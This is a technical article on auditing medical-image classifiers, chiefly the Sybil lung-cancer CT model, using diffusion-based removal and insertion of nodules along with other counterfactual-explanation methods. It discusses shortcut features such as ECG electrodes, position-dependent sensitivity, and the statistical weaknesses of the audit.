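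Sobieski and colleagues call this being right for the wrong reasons. That may be too strong, since the background can contain real signs of risk, such as emphysema, and Sybil's developers intended it to use more than nodules. Still, the explanation shows that the marked nodules had no net effect on this patient's score, which a radiologist would want to know before relying on the score.

These patients are all examples, and the audit introduced the relative nodule contribution partly to find scans where Sybil's reasoning might be flawed. The examples show that such errors occur, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

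### Looking beyond nodules

SHNAP can only find effects of nodules that someone has marked. Sobieski and colleagues therefore developed a generalised version, gSHNAP, which analyses arbitrary regions of the scan instead. The diffusion model fills each region with typical content, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

The candidate regions were the areas with high weights in Sybil's own attention map. Editing them measures whether they affect the score. Unlike the nodule audit, this version requires access to the network's internals. It could also miss some influential regions, because a feature could affect the score through max pooling without having a high attention weight.

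Many of the selected regions affected the score without overlapping any nodule. In one patient, two of five regions were outside the body. The most influential region contained what looked like the metal snaps of a hospital gown, pressed between the patient's back and the scanner table. Another contained part of the chin, which lowered the predicted risk. Sobieski and colleagues suggest that Sybil treated it as a large benign nodule, but this is a guess. In other patients, the score depended on an enlarged thyroid or a metal object behind the back.

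The clearest failure was in a patient without cancer. The predicted risk would have been half as high without two ECG electrodes, which were stuck symmetrically to the chest to record the heartbeat. Sobieski and colleagues think the electrodes were probably there to synchronise the scan with the heart, and that Sybil had learned to associate them with serious illness. This would be the same kind of shortcut as relying on the taped monitoring leads in the hypothetical hospital at the start.

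The edit shows that these electrodes raised this patient's score, but not how many other patients the association affects or where Sybil learned it. Researchers could measure how widespread the effect is by removing the electrodes from every scan that has them and reporting the full distribution of score changes. They could also check whether cancer was more common among the NLST patients who wore electrodes, as a first step toward finding out whether the association came from the training data.

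### Random regions and the background

The audit also used gSHNAP on control edits to random regions of lung. Their contributions were near zero, so the large effects elsewhere aren't just a general reaction to editing.

However, the control covers only the lungs, and the electrodes, gown snaps and chin were outside them. A closer control for the electrodes would replace patches of bare skin and adjacent air of the same size. If those edits also left the score unchanged, it would be much more certain that the electrodes themselves were responsible.

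In many patients, most of the predicted risk remains after the nodules are removed, yet small random regions of lung contribute almost nothing. Some of the remaining risk may come from areas of high attention. Sybil may also use features spread across the scan, such as widespread emphysema, which no small edit can remove.

Sobieski and colleagues found weak evidence of such a feature when they compared the baseline $\mu$ with patients' ages. The baseline tended to be higher in older patients, both in LUNA25 ($p=0.05$) and in the internal scans ($p=0.027$). They suggest that Sybil infers age from signs such as bone density. But this evidence is a correlation across patients rather than the result of an edit, and older patients may also have more emphysema or a longer history of smoking. To test the explanation directly, researchers would have to alter bone density throughout a scan without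 altering the lungs, and check whether the baseline changed.

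## Inserting a structure at a chosen place

Removing nodules shows how a classifier responds to the nodules that patients already have, but it can't separate the effect of a nodule from the effect of its location. Sybil gave little weight to some cancers near the lining of the lung. Their location may have been the reason, but they also differed from other nodules in size, shape and surroundings, and no patient has the same nodule in two places.

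A researcher can insert the same nodule at many places in a scan and compare the model's scores. The researcher can also insert a biopsy-proven cancer into a scan of healthy lungs, which should raise a good cancer model's estimate. If the estimate hardly changes, the researcher has found a blind spot without waiting for a patient with cancer in that location.

### Moving a nodule between patients

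Sobieski and colleagues call their insertion method SNAP, short for Substitutive Nodule Attribution Probing. It uses the same diffusion bridge as the removals, but the bridge starts from a pasted nodule instead of an empty hole:

1. Cut a nodule out of the donor's scan along its mask.
2. Choose a coordinate $c$ in the recipient's lung. Move the nodule and its mask there, and overwrite the tissue.
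3. Run the bridge's forward process up to a time $\tau$ between 0 and 1. This partly fades the masked voxels and adds noise to them.
4. Run the reverse process from $\tau$ back to 0. The network takes the surrounding tissue into account as it redraws the masked voxels.
5. Run Sybil on the result and subtract the log-odds of the untouched scan. The difference is the nodule's log-odds shift at $c$.

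Each new position requires a separate run of both the diffusion model and Sybil, so a detailed map takes far more computing time than explaining a scan by removal.

The bridge leaves everything outside the mask unchanged, so an inserted cancer lacks the changes a real one can cause around it, such as pulling the lining inwards. Sybil may therefore respond less to an inserted cancer than to a real one with the same appearance. Removal has the opposite problem because it leaves those surrounding changes behind.

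The nodule's diagnosis also applies only to the donor. No biopsy can show whether the nodule would be a cancer in the recipient, whose age and smoking history may be quite different. SNAP can test whether Sybil responds to the appearance of a cancer, but not whether the new risk estimate is right.

### Why partial noise blends the nodule in

If a researcher simply pastes a nodule into a scan, the seam is visible and the nodule's grain may come from a different scanner. Running the bridge all the way to $\tau = 1$ would remove the seam but also the nodule, so SNAP stops at an intermediate $\tau$.

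Sobieski and colleagues justify this with a theorem from a 2009 paper by Sergio Verdú. Let $p^1$ be the distribution of ordinary scans and $p^2$ the distribution of scans with a pasted nodule. Both go through the same forward process. The theorem describes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how different two distributions are that equals zero only when they are identical:

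$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^1_t \,\|\, p^2_t) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^1_0 \,\|\, p^2_0) - \frac{1}{2}\int_0^t J(s)\,ds.$$

Here $J(s)$ is the average squared difference between the scores of the two distributions at time $s$, where the score is the gradient that the bridge's network learns to estimate. Since $J(s)$ can't be negative, the divergence can only fall as the noise increases. The network was trained only on ordinary scans, so it can denoise the pasted scans more reliably as they come closer to ordinary ones.

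A single voxel shows why the nodule can survive while the seam disappears. In the simplified bridge with a constant noise level $g$, two voxels whose values start a distance $d$ apart are later separated by

$$\frac{d}{g}\sqrt{\frac{1-t}{t}}$$

standard deviations of the noise. The table uses $g = 0.1$. A difference of 0.8 could be the contrast between a solid nodule and the air-filled lung around it, and a difference of 0.05 could be a slight mismatch at the seam.

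| $\tau$ | Original content left | Separation for a difference of 0.8 | Separation for a difference of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 24 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 12 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 8 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 2.7 | 0.2 |

At $\tau = 0.3$ the nodule is still obvious, but the mismatch is smaller than the noise, so the network can replace it with something that fits. These numbers are only a guide, because the audit's noise level isn't constant and the network combines information from many voxels.

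If $\tau$ is too small, the seam and the foreign grain remain, and Sybil may respond to them instead of the nodule. If it is too large, the network replaces more of the nodule with what usually lies in that part of the lung. Fine details such as a cancer's spiky edges are likely to disappear first, so a nodule could remain visible after blending but no longer look malignant.

The theorem guarantees that the divergence never grows, but not that it is small at any particular time before the end. Sobieski and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that the theorem guarantees a valid sample from the ordinary distribution at $\tau$. If the two distributions had become identical at $\tau = 0.3$, denoising would produce ordinary scans, which rarely have a nodule at the chosen spot. The inserted nodule survives because the distributions still differ. The theorem explains why some noise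 helps, but researchers can't use it to decide how much to add or to judge whether the result looks real.

### How the radiologists chose the blending time

To choose $\tau$, the researchers made insertions at 11 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Two radiologists compared 110 pairs of scans, each pair showing a nodule in its original place and in its new one. They judged whether the inserted nodule differed visibly from the original in its structure or its signs of malignancy, and whether it fitted the background. At low values they saw artefacts, and at high values the nodules had changed too much. The best balance was at 0.3, where the nodules consistently kept their properties without visible artefacts. All later experiments use this value.

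The study is too small to determine the best value of $\tau$ precisely. If the pairs were spread evenly, each value was tested on ten pairs. Even a perfect result on ten pairs gives an exact 95% confidence interval with a lower bound of 69%, or 83% if both radiologists' answers count separately. A sixth or more of the insertions at 0.3 could therefore have visible flaws. Neighbouring values such as 0.2 and 0.4 might work equally well.

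The radiologists also had an easier task here than in the removal study, where they had to say whether tissue was real. In the insertion study they compared a synthetic nodule with a reference, so the results don't show whether they would have mistaken the nodule for a real one.

A single value of $\tau$ may not suit every nodule. A hazy nodule differs less in density from the surrounding lung than a solid one does, so the same amount of noise hides more of it. If Sybil responds weakly to an inserted hazy nodule, the reason may be that blending made the nodule fainter. Judging solid and hazy nodules separately would show whether they need different values of $\tau$.

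### Controlling for the edit itself

The SNAP score compares the edited scan with an untouched one. Besides adding a nodule, the edit also removes the tissue at that position, and the network redraws everything inside the mask. Either change could affect Sybil's output.

A simple control would be to apply the same mask at the same position without pasting anything, add noise up to 0.3, denoise, and run Sybil again. This would show how much of the shift comes from redrawing the region. Pasting in healthy lung from the donor would be a closer control, because it would also carry over the grain of the donor's scan. Sobieski and colleagues report neither control.

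In their nearest equivalent to the missing control, they filled random regions of lung and found almost no effect on Sybil's output. That test is more demanding in one way, because the bridge had to generate the whole region, whereas redrawing at $\tau = 0.3$ keeps much of the original content. But the filled regions didn't match the inserted nodules in size and position, and the test can't show whether redrawing has a larger effect right next to the chest wall.

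Traces of the edit are unlikely to explain the largest SNAP scores. The colour scales on the averaged maps run to 5 or 6 in log-odds for malignant nodules, and a shift of 5 would raise a risk from 1% to 60%. The scales for benign nodules also run to about 5, so Sybil reacts strongly to those too in some positions. The missing control matters more for small differences between locations, such as the one near the lining of the lung.

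### Mapping the lungs

For the most detailed map, Sobieski and colleagues inserted one malignant nodule at more than 5,000 positions in a single patient. In lungs that hold five litres, these positions would be about a centimetre apart. The scores generally changed smoothly from place to place, which suggests the random noise in each insertion had little effect on them.

However, the effect varied with the nodule's position. The nodule raised Sybil's risk estimate strongly at the base of the lung and less near the lining. At a third position, Sybil failed to detect it at all, perhaps because it was lost among the surrounding tissue. A radiologist could check this explanation by looking at the edited scan. The failure is more worrying if the nodule is easy to see there than if it is hard to see, which would make the mistake understandable.

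The larger experiment inserted ten malignant and ten benign nodules, each at about 900 positions in each of 12 patients' scans, producing roughly 200,000 edited scans. The researchers averaged the scores within each lobe of the lungs and tested whether they depended on the lobe and on the patient.

Both upper lobes gave higher scores than the middle and lower lobes ($p \leq 0.009$). The right middle lobe was indistinguishable from the lower lobes, and the left and right lungs gave equivalent results. This fits clinical practice, since the Mayo and PanCan (Brock) risk calculators count an upper-lobe location as evidence of cancer.

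Every lobe received the same 20 nodules, so the difference in SNAP scores must come from the location or the tissue around it. Ordinary scans could not have shown this so clearly, because nodules in the upper lobes may also look different from nodules elsewhere. Sybil may have learned from its training data that upper-lobe nodules are more dangerous, or nodules there may stand out more. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could compare the difference in scores with the fixed amount that each of the two calculators adds to the log-odds for an upper-lobe nodule.

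Sobieski and colleagues found no sign that the lobe effect varied between patients ($p \approx 1.0$) and conclude that it is a general property of Sybil. A p-value so close to 1 more likely reflects an insensitive test. Their analysis had only patient and lobe as factors, so it counted the large differences between nodules as noise. But every patient and lobe received the same nodules, so these differences largely cancel when the averages are compared. Including the nodule as a third factor would make the test much more sensitive and would probably also strengthen the evidence for the lobe effect itself.

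The scores also differed between patients ($p < 0.001$). Because SNAP subtracts each patient's original score, this means that the same nodules raise the log-odds more in some scans than in others, not that some patients naturally trigger higher risks, as Sobieski and colleagues conclude. This is evidence against their suggestion that Sybil processes nodules independently of the background. Max pooling could be one cause of the difference, if some of the patients already had a large nodule.

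### The weaker response near the lining

To test whether Sybil is less sensitive near the lining, the researchers fitted a line predicting the SNAP score from the nodule's distance to the lining. Scores rose with distance ($p < 0.001$). They call this a radial sensitivity bias and treat it as a critical failure.

Distance explained only 7.1% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27. The p-value adds little, because with 200,000 independent samples even a correlation of 0.01 would reach $p < 0.001$. These samples also aren't independent, because they come from 20 nodules and 12 scans.

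When the researchers let the effect of distance differ between nodules, the explained variance rose to 45.5%. They conclude that malignant nodules lose their effect near the lining while benign ones keep theirs. However, some nodules raise the score more than others wherever they are, and a model that includes each nodule's identity can also account for this variation. To isolate the role of distance, the researchers would have to compare the 45.5% with the variance explained by a model that includes the nodule's identity but not its location.

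Benign nodules might also seem unaffected because their effect is small to begin with. If every nodule lost a third of its effect near the lining, a malignant nodule's shift of 3.0 would fall by 1.0, while a benign nodule's shift of 0.3 would fall by only 0.1. Comparing the losses as percentages would show whether Sybil treats the two kinds differently.

The insertion could cause some of the weakening. Next to the chest wall, the mask has dense tissue on one side, and the bridge may blend the nodule into it. But in the removal experiments, the classifier also gave little weight to real cancers near the lining, and blending can't have caused that. Only a few patients had such cancers, so these results support the finding but don't show how large the effect is.

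Whether a weak response is a mistake depends on how dangerous such nodules are. Sobieski and colleagues are concerned because adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, mostly arises in the outer part of the lung. But a risk model should estimate how likely a nodule there is to be cancer, which also depends on how many harmless nodules occur there. If harmless nodules are even more concentrated near the lining than cancers are, a good model should give a nodule there less weight. Researchers could check this with the nodules in LUNA25.

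### Is zero-padding the cause?

Sobieski and colleagues suspect that padding is the cause. A convolutional network calculates each value from a small neighbourhood of the image, and at the edge of the image, part of that neighbourhood is missing. Most networks fill the gap with zeros, which is called zero-padding. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) argues that most networks trained with fixed padding probably contain neurons that respond to the padding.

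The explanation comes from *Mind the Pad*, in which Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) investigated a traffic-light detector that would find a small light in one video frame and miss it in the next, after the car had moved slightly. Much as SNAP does with a nodule, they placed a traffic light at many positions and recorded the detector's score for each. The score dropped sharply in certain bands of the image. In one street scene, a clearly visible light scored only 7% inside such a band but got a high score when they shifted the whole picture up or down. When they replaced the zero padding with mirrored values from the border, the scores became nearly even.

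The chest wall and usually some air lie between the lining of the lung and the edge of the image. But the bands in the traffic-light detector weren't confined to the edge. When Alsallakh and colleagues gave the detector a blank image, the distortion was one pixel wide after the second layer, thickened in later layers, and began to spread inwards at about the eighth.

Sybil's encoder is deep enough for something similar to happen. An unofficial version of Sybil on the model-sharing site Hugging Face builds the encoder from a standard 3D network with 18 layers. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.video.resnet*, each of that network's 3 × 3 × 3 convolutions adds a border of zeros one voxel wide. Tracing the layers shows that each value in the final grid depends on a window of up to 219 × 219 pixels and 109 slices. Zeros at the edge can therefore affect values centred up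 to 109 pixels away. On a slice that covers 36 cm with 512 pixels, this is nearly 8 cm, easily far enough to reach the lining at the side of the chest. If Sybil works on smaller images, the zeros reach even further into the body.

This makes the explanation possible, but other evidence counts against it. ECG electrodes on the skin and metal snaps outside the body strongly affected Sybil's score in some patients, although they are closer to the image edge than any nodule. Padding could still make malignant nodules lose their effect while benign ones keep theirs, because the distortion in the traffic-light detector varied between features, but the theory doesn't predict which nodules would be affected.

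Poor contrast is a simpler explanation. A nodule in the middle of the lung is surrounded by air-filled tissue, while one against the chest wall touches tissue of similar density, which hides part of its outline. Spiky edges, which are more common in malignant nodules, would be harder to detect there, so poor contrast could affect malignant nodules more.

The lung's shape makes it possible to test the two explanations, because the lining also covers the side of the lung facing the heart, near the middle of the image. Poor contrast should weaken Sybil's response there too, whereas padding should have much less effect. Sobieski and colleagues could repeat their regression with distance to the lining and distance to the image edge as separate variables.

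A more direct test would copy the traffic-light experiment. Researchers could shift a scan sideways within its frame, fill the empty strip with air and score the same inserted nodule again. If the weak zone stays in the same part of the frame, padding is responsible, but if it moves with the lining, the cause is the anatomy or what Sybil has learned about it.

### Other ways to insert a structure

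Engineers have long inserted lesions into medical images to test computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots for a radiologist to check. They know where each lesion is, so they can count how many the software finds. Counting hits and misses is often enough to test a detector, but testing a risk model requires a finer measure, because a nodule may change the estimated risk without pushing it over a threshold.

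UPMC (2021), a hospital group in Pittsburgh, describes a study of mammograms (breast X-rays) whose main result is also counts of this kind. The researchers trained a cancer classifier to more than 80% accuracy, then used a GAN to insert cancerous regions into negative images and remove them from positive ones. AuntMinnie's *Tampered medical images can fool both AI and radiologists* reports that the classifier labelled 209 of 319 negative images positive after the insertions, and 42 of 44 positive images negative after the removals. The classifier clearly responded to the edits, but an image whose cancer score rose from 49% to 51% counts as much as one whose score rose from 5% to 95%. The counts also don't show which part of an edit changed the label.

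In *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018) trained a CycleGAN to translate images in both directions between two collections, 362 healthy mammograms and 318 with potentially cancerous masses. The user doesn't choose where a mass goes. During training, the network first changed brightness and contrast, then made the breast tissue denser, later thickened the skin, and only at the end added or removed masses. It tended to put malignant-looking masses on top of existing structures, such as islands of breast tissue.

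A method like this can't isolate the effect of a mass. Dense breast tissue is itself a risk factor for cancer, so a good classifier might raise its estimate even if the mass had no effect.

The modified mammograms also looked less realistic at higher resolution. At 256 × 256 pixels, only one of three radiologists could pick them out better than chance, with an AUC of 0.66. At 512 × 408 pixels, all three recognised them easily, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97. Becker and colleagues mainly attribute this to the finer detail, though the radiologists also knew more about the artefacts the second time, which may have helped. Clinical mammograms have about a hundred times as many pixels as the 512 × 408 images. SNAP avoids part of this problem by working on a small cube of the scan instead of shrinking the whole image.

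Text instructions offer another way to insert a disease. In *InstructX2X*, Min, You and colleagues edit chest X-rays in response to instructions such as adding oedema (fluid in the lungs). This suits diseases that spread through tissue and can't be cut out of a donor's scan as one object. Their model learned from 11,703 pairs of X-rays, each pair showing the same patient at two times, with expert-checked descriptions of the changes.

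To decide where to edit, the model predicts the noise in the image twice, with and without the instruction. Places where the predictions differ are relevant to the instruction. The method edits only those that fall within areas where radiologists had marked the disease in other patients. A user can also supply a mask, which would make the method more like SNAP.

To check whether edits had changed anything else, Min and colleagues ran other networks that predict a patient's race and age from an X-ray. The table lists each editor's scores for preserving these attributes, with real X-rays for comparison.

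| Images | Race preserved | Age preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 99.6 | 88.6 |
| RoentGen | 50.5 | 18.7 |
| LLM-CXR | 51.8 | 9.9 |
| RadEdit | 81.8 | 46.6 |
| BiomedJourney | 83.2 | 69.0 |
| InstructX2X, edits anywhere | 90.4 | 76.2 |
| InstructX2X, edits restricted | 98.8 | 83.9 |

RoentGen and LLM-CXR generate new X-rays from text rather than edit existing ones, so their low scores are unsurprising. The other two are editors, but they also changed the patient's apparent race and age, which is a serious flaw for an audit. Sybil tends to score nodule-free scans higher in older patients, so an editor that made a patient look older might raise the predicted risk without inserting any disease. The last two rows use the same trained model, so comparing them shows how much restricting the edit helps.

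*MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) explains classifiers of heart images by swapping segments between real patients' scans instead of generating tissue. For a model that predicts high blood pressure from cardiac MRI, a user can replace the left ventricle's muscular wall, its cavity or the right ventricle's cavity with the same part from another patient's scan. The classifier then runs on the recombined image. Doctors expect the muscle to thicken in people with high blood pressure, so inserting a thinner wall should lower the predicted probability.

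The user can try segments from many donors to check whether a result depends on one unusual heart. Guo and colleagues argue that the images are plausible because every part comes from a real scan. The two medical experts who evaluated the tool found it helpful for reasoning about the model, but they doubted that the images were plausible, because the parts of a heart depend on each other in shape and function. A thick wall from one patient may not fit around another patient's cavity, and the combination may never occur in a living person. A small nodule depends much less on its surroundings, so researchers can move it to many parts of the lung and the scan could still belong to a real patient.

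## Searching for the edit that changes the decision

An auditor who removes or inserts a nodule has already decided that nodules are worth testing. A researcher who doesn't know what a classifier relies on can instead use an algorithm to search for a counterfactual explanation, which is an edited scan that changes the classifier's decision, and then see what the algorithm changed.

### What the search minimises

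Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, credit Wachter and colleagues with first writing this search as an optimisation problem. The version in *Auditing Sybil* weighs closeness to the original image $x$ against the probability of a target output $y'$. Methods for medical images usually add a realism term, a penalty $r(x')$ for images that don't resemble real scans:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') - \lambda\,p(y'\mid x') + \gamma\,r(x').$$

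Here $x'$ is a candidate image and $d(x,x')$ is its distance from the original. The constants $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ weight the last two terms.

Suppose a classifier gives a scan a 10% probability of being healthy. The algorithm can leave the scan alone, make a small edit (distance 0.1) that raises the probability to 55%, or make a large edit (distance 0.4) that raises it to 95%. All three versions look equally real. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the algorithm leaves the scan alone, with $\lambda = 0.5$ it picks the small edit, and with $\lambda = 1$ it picks the large one. The explanation for the same scan and classifier therefore depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

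The realism term deals with a well-known weakness of neural networks. Invisibly small changes to many pixels can flip a network's output. These adversarial examples satisfy the first two terms very well, but a radiologist can't learn anything from them.

### Why several things change at once

Suppose a classifier's log-odds are a weighted sum of three features of a chest X-ray: the haziness of the lungs (weight 3), the width of the heart (weight 2) and the brightness of the image (weight 1). A patient's log-odds are 1.4, or 80%, and the researcher wants an edit that lowers them to −1.4, or 20%. If $d$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, the smallest sufficient edit changes each feature in proportion to its weight $w_i$:

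$$\Delta x_i = \frac{-2.8\,w_i}{w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2}.$$

The three features change by −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, which lowers the log-odds by 1.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Someone comparing the two X-rays would see clearer lungs, a narrower heart and a darker picture, but couldn't tell that the lungs account for almost two-thirds of the drop.

If $d$ is instead the sum of the absolute changes, the smallest edit lowers the haziness by 0.93 and changes nothing else. The same person might now conclude that the classifier does not use the heart.

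Despite this ambiguity, a search can expose unexpected features, as DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) showed for five classifiers of skin images in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*. They used generative models to edit images until the classifiers changed their predictions about melanoma, a skin cancer, and asked dermatologists to describe how the images had changed. Some changes were to the pattern of pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also use, but others were to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the picture, which a researcher who edited only lesions would have missed.

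### A GAN with a dial

Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, trained a GAN to make these edits without a new search for each image. A user gives the GAN a chest X-ray and a desired probability $c$, and it redraws the X-ray so that the classifier's output comes close to $c$. For a classifier that detects enlarged hearts, the heart in the redrawn X-ray gradually widens as $c$ increases from 0 to 1.

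The training objective has three parts, which match the terms of the search:

- For realism, a second network tries to distinguish the GAN's images from real X-rays.
- For the target, a penalty grows with the gap between $c$ and the classifier's actual output.
- For closeness, the GAN must return the X-ray unchanged when $c$ equals its current output, and must be able to undo its own edits.

Singla and colleagues counted an edit as successful if it moved the predicted probability by more than 0.8. The GAN's edits succeeded on 91% of X-rays for enlarged hearts, 97% for fluid around the lungs and 98% for fluid in the lungs.

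It was much worse at keeping other things unchanged. When an X-ray showed a pacemaker, an automatic detector found it in only 52% of the edited versions, though the detector is about 80% accurate, so the true figure may differ. Losing the pacemaker is a problem because a classifier might use it as a shortcut. If it vanishes while the heart shrinks, a reader can't tell from the two images which change affected the decision. Singla and colleagues report that pacemakers had little effect on this classifier, but they needed separate experiments to find that out.

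They also measured the width of the heart relative to the chest. This ratio rose when the GAN edited X-rays towards "enlarged heart" and fell when it edited them in the other direction ($p < 0.0001$). They conclude that the classifier uses clinically relevant features, which is plausible, but the result is weaker evidence than it looks. The second network assesses both whether an image looks real and whether it resembles real X-rays with the score $c$. Training therefore pushes the GAN to draw anything that is common in high-scoring X-rays, even if the classifier does not use it.

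### Translating between healthy and diseased

Another design builds on image-to-image translation, such as the CycleGAN that Becker and colleagues used on mammograms. An ordinary CycleGAN never consults a classifier, so its edits reflect differences between the healthy and diseased images in its training data. Mertes and colleagues added the classifier to the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + 10\,L_{\text{cycle}} + L_{\text{identity}} + L_{\text{counter}}.$$

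The first term rewards realistic images in both directions of translation. The second penalizes differences between an image and the result of translating it there and back. The third penalizes changes to an image that is already in the target collection. The new term, $L_{\text{counter}}$, is the squared difference between the classifier's output for the translated image and complete certainty in the target class.

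They tested this on X-rays with and without the hazy patches typical of pneumonia. With the new term, 94.7% of the translations changed the classifier's decision, compared with 37.8% for an ordinary CycleGAN. An ordinary CycleGAN may do worse partly because it changes too little. When Singla and colleagues showed its edits to radiology residents, the residents often commented that nothing visible had changed.

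Requiring the classifier to be completely certain of the new decision produces exaggerated edits. Mertes and colleagues chose this requirement deliberately for readers without medical training, and they suggest that experts might prefer a confidence target just past 50%.

### Guiding a diffusion model

Diffusion models have since overtaken GANs for this purpose because they train more stably and produce more realistic and varied images. The search adds noise to the original image and then removes it in small steps, pushing the image towards the target at each one. In a method called DiME, the push combines the gradients of three losses:

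$$\lambda_c \nabla L_c + \lambda_1 \nabla L_1 + \lambda_p \nabla L_{\text{perc}}.$$

Here $L_c$ is small when the classifier predicts the target, $L_1$ measures the pixel difference from the original, and $L_{\text{perc}}$ measures the difference in features that a neural network extracts.

Classifiers don't learn from noisy images, so their gradients are unreliable halfway through the process. DiME solves this by running a complete second diffusion process at every step to obtain a clean image. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, replaced this with a single estimate,

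$$\bar{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\hat{\varepsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}},$$

which subtracts the predicted noise $\hat{\varepsilon}$ from the noisy image $x_t$ and rescales the result. The known number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ gives the share of the original signal's variance that remains. For 1,000 photographs of faces, this cut the computing time from 12 hours to 46 minutes. Their method, FastDiME, also confines the edit to the places where the estimate differs most from the original.

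The researchers then used FastDiME to test for shortcuts they had chosen in advance. For pacemakers, they trained three classifiers to detect enlarged hearts. In the classifiers' training data, 100%, 75% and 50% of the patients with enlarged hearts had a pacemaker, respectively. They added or removed pacemakers in a balanced set of test images and recorded the average change in the predicted probability. They did the same for chest drains in patients with a collapsed lung and for rulers in photographs of skin cancer.

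| Edit | 100% of diseased training images show the object | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove pacemaker | −0.40 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| Add pacemaker | +0.26 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Remove chest drain | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Add chest drain | +0.22 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Remove ruler | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Add ruler | +0.20 | +0.09 | +0.03 |

The effects grow with the bias in the training data, as they should if the method works, because a separate classifier that only detects the object guides the edit. The classifier under test has no influence on the edited image, so the change in its output is a real measurement, as it is when an auditor removes a nodule.

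Removing chest drains may have had little effect because FastDiME left traces of them, or because the predictions were so close to 1 that a real loss of evidence hardly changed them. Reporting log-odds would help distinguish these explanations. The edits also cause some noise. For the classifier trained on balanced data, adding or removing a pacemaker changed individual predictions by 0.12 on average, although the changes in the two directions almost cancelled out.

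Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, used guided diffusion on photographs of the retina. Their classifier detects diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina's blood vessels and causes small bleeds and deposits. They varied the weight on staying close to the original and counted how often the edit failed to change the classifier's decision:

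| Failed edits | Closeness weight 0.3 | Closeness weight 0.5 | Closeness weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy to diseased | 0% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Diseased to healthy | 6% | 14% | 27% |

Adding disease was easier than removing it, as Mertes and colleagues also found for pneumonia. At a weight of 0.2, the lesions disappeared almost completely, but the search also altered the blood vessels. Ilanchezian and colleagues chose a weight of 0.5.

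When the ordinary classifier guided the search, it often added lesions that people could hardly see. The researchers therefore trained a second classifier to resist adversarial examples, which made it less accurate but gave it more useful gradients. They combined the two by keeping the second classifier's gradient within a fixed angle of the ordinary classifier's, which made the lesions clear and realistic.

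This is good for teaching, but questionable for an audit. If faint changes can flip the ordinary classifier's decision, the clearer pictures don't show that important fact. Weng and colleagues similarly recommend robust classifiers for generating images but not for explanations, which are meant to explain the classifier as it is.

The generator's limitations can also make the edits misleading. Only about 1% of the training photographs from the screening programme showed the two most advanced stages of retinopathy, and the edited images never reproduced the large bleeds typical of those stages. The diffusion model may be unable to draw large bleeds, so their absence from the edits does not show that the classifier ignores them.

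### Inpainting trained against the classifier

Shvetsov, Ariva and colleagues (2024), in *COIN*, trained an inpainter to edit abnormal CT slices so that a classifier labels them normal. They wanted to outline kidney tumours without needing radiologists to draw outlines for training. They trained the classifier on one label per slice, and the difference between a slice and its edited version shows where the tumour was.

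COIN predicts a change and adds it to the original slice, so it doesn't have to redraw the parts that should stay the same. Its training objective contains the usual terms for realism, closeness and the classifier's output. A fourth term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels of the change, which favours compact edits over scattered ones. In a test on artificial lesions, 99.7% of the edits succeeded, compared with 64.2% without the classifier's term.

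On real tumours, the researchers compared the edited regions with outlines drawn by radiologists. They divided the area of overlap by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scores 1. COIN scored 0.43, a rebuilt version of the GAN with a dial scored 0.35, and three saliency methods scored about 0.29. However, they describe removing noise and keeping only the largest connected region only for the two counterfactual methods. If the saliency maps weren't cleaned up the same way, the comparison favours COIN.

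COIN and the Sybil audit's inpainter both replace a tumour with healthy-looking tissue, but only COIN's training used the classifier's output. That makes COIN unsuitable for measuring how much the tumour contributed to the output. Its training pushed the output towards zero, so a large drop mainly shows that the training worked. Even if part of the tumour remained, COIN could still lower the output by changing something else that the classifier responds to.

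### Confining the search to a region

A photograph of a jay shows how far an unrestricted search can spread. An existing method edited the photograph until a classifier predicted a different bird, a bulbul. It changed the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, use this example to argue that the search should be allowed to change only a region chosen beforehand. They describe the edited image $\hat{x}$ as a sample from

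$$p\Big(\hat{x} \;\Big|\; \arg\max_{k}\, p(k \mid \hat{x}) = y', \;\; (1-R)\odot \hat{x} = (1-R)\odot x\Big).$$

The mask $R$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The first condition requires the classifier's top prediction to be the target class $y'$. The second requires every pixel outside the region to keep its original value. Among the images that meet both conditions, the more realistic ones are more likely.

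Like the later Sybil audit, the method fills a region of the image using a diffusion bridge, but it steers the filling with the classifier's gradient. The bridge can start from a partly noised version of the original content, which preserves more of it. The audit also does this when it inserts a nodule, to blend it in. A user can draw the region by hand, or the software can select it from a saliency map. The software divides the map into small squares, adds up the scores in each and keeps the highest-scoring squares, for example until they cover 5% of the image.

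Sobieski and colleagues say that if the search is confined to the jay's head, one can be certain that the new prediction is based on the changes to the head. That is right for the head as a whole, because nothing else changed. But the head's colour, shape and markings can still change together, and when they do, the edit doesn't show which of them changed the prediction.

A successful edit also doesn't show that the edited region mattered for the original prediction. If the search could change only an empty patch of lung, it might draw a tumour there and change the prediction from "healthy" to "cancer". This would show that the classifier responds to tumours in that place, but not that the empty patch had much influence on the original prediction.

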